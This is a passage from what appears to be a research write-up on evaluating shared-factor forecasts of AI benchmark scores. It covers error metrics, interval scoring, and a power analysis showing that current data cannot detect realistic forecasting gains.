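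It would be better to make the 12-month forecasts one quarter at a time, feeding each forecast back into the model, than to fit a separate equation for each horizon as Stock and Watson did, because nine quarters of data contain only five pairs of dates a year apart. Frontier records can't fall, so the analyst should raise any forecast below the current record to that record.

The main measure would be mean squared error in logits. The analyst should fix the clipping threshold in advance and repeat the test with another one. A second set of results would exclude periods with benchmark-specific jumps. If the analyst makes a 12-month forecast every quarter, one jump affects four successive forecasts, and all four must be excluded. These results can explain why a method did better or worse, but they can't replace the full results because nobody knows in advance when a jump will happen.

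Each method should also give intervals. An 80% interval ought to contain about 80% of the outcomes, but a forecaster can always achieve high coverage with very wide intervals. The interval score penalises both width and misses, so lower is better. For an 80% interval, it adds the width to ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. An interval 2 logits wide that contains the outcome scores 2, while one 1 logit wide that misses by 0.3 logits scores 4.

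Shared factors might improve prediction intervals even if they don't improve forecasts of single scores. Suppose the forecast errors on 30 benchmarks each have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits and a pairwise correlation of 0.3. The average of the 30 errors then has a standard deviation of 0.28 logits. Someone who treated the errors as independent would calculate 0.09 and be far too confident about the overall level of AI scores a year ahead. The test should therefore check intervals for the panel average as well as for each benchmark.

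### How large a gain the data could reveal

If the first nine of the panel's 16 quarters serve to fit the models, the first forecast starts from the first quarter of 2025.

| Horizon | Possible forecast dates | Forecasts that don't overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 | 7 |
| 6 months | 6 | 3 |
| 12 months | 4 | 1 |

Monthly data wouldn't help much. Three-month forecasts made in successive months overlap by two months, so the extra forecast errors would add little new information.

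To compare two methods, the analyst can average each method's squared errors over all benchmarks at each date and subtract one average from the other. Bernardini and Cubadda use a small-sample version of the Diebold–Mariano test to judge whether the average difference is large compared with its variation over time. For forecasts one quarter ahead, this amounts to an ordinary t-test on seven differences.

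The power of this test depends on how much the gain varies. Let $\rho$ be the share of the separate forecasts' error variance that comes from a surprise common to all benchmarks, and let $g$ be the share that a factor model can predict. If the errors are normally distributed and independent from one quarter to the next, the quarterly gain has an average of $g$ and a standard deviation of

$$s=\sqrt{2g^2+4g\left(\rho-g+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)}.$$

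Suppose common surprises cause 30% of the error variance and the factor model can predict a third of that. The model then cuts the mean squared error by 10% on average. With 30 benchmarks, the gain has a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across quarters, because the unpredictable part of the surprise is often larger than the part the model predicted.

With seven quarters and that much variation, the average gain would have to reach about 31% to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the analyst would usually miss a real gain of 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the analyst would need about 86 quarterly forecasts, which would take more than 21 years. Even adding unlimited benchmarks would only reduce this to just under 80 quarters, because the same surprises would affect the new benchmarks.

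At six months, there are only three non-overlapping forecasts, so with the same variation the required gain would be over 80%. At 12 months, there is only one, so the variation can't be estimated. Having so few non-overlapping forecasts also makes interval coverage hard to judge. If all benchmarks tended to miss together, the measured coverage of a perfectly calibrated 80% interval would have a standard error of 15 percentage points after seven quarters.

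Larger gains also vary more from quarter to quarter. By the same formula, a gain of 57%, as in the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, has a standard deviation of at least 81 percentage points, so the average gain over seven quarters would have to reach about 75% to be significant. A test on today's data could therefore easily miss a 57% gain, and it would almost certainly miss average gains as small as the 4% to 7% that Bernardini and Cubadda found at horizons of three to 12 months. Stock and Watson's relative error of 0.63 for industrial production had a standard error of 0.25, even with 29 years of monthly forecasts.

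Only more history can properly settle whether shared-factor forecasts are better. Forecasters can start collecting it now by publishing forecasts from every method before the scores arrive. That would add four quarterly comparisons a year and prevent anyone from adjusting the models or the choice of benchmarks afterwards. Separate frontier series for each large developer would add some information sooner, because companies' progress has sped up at different times. However, companies often adopt the same methods, so their series aren't independent.
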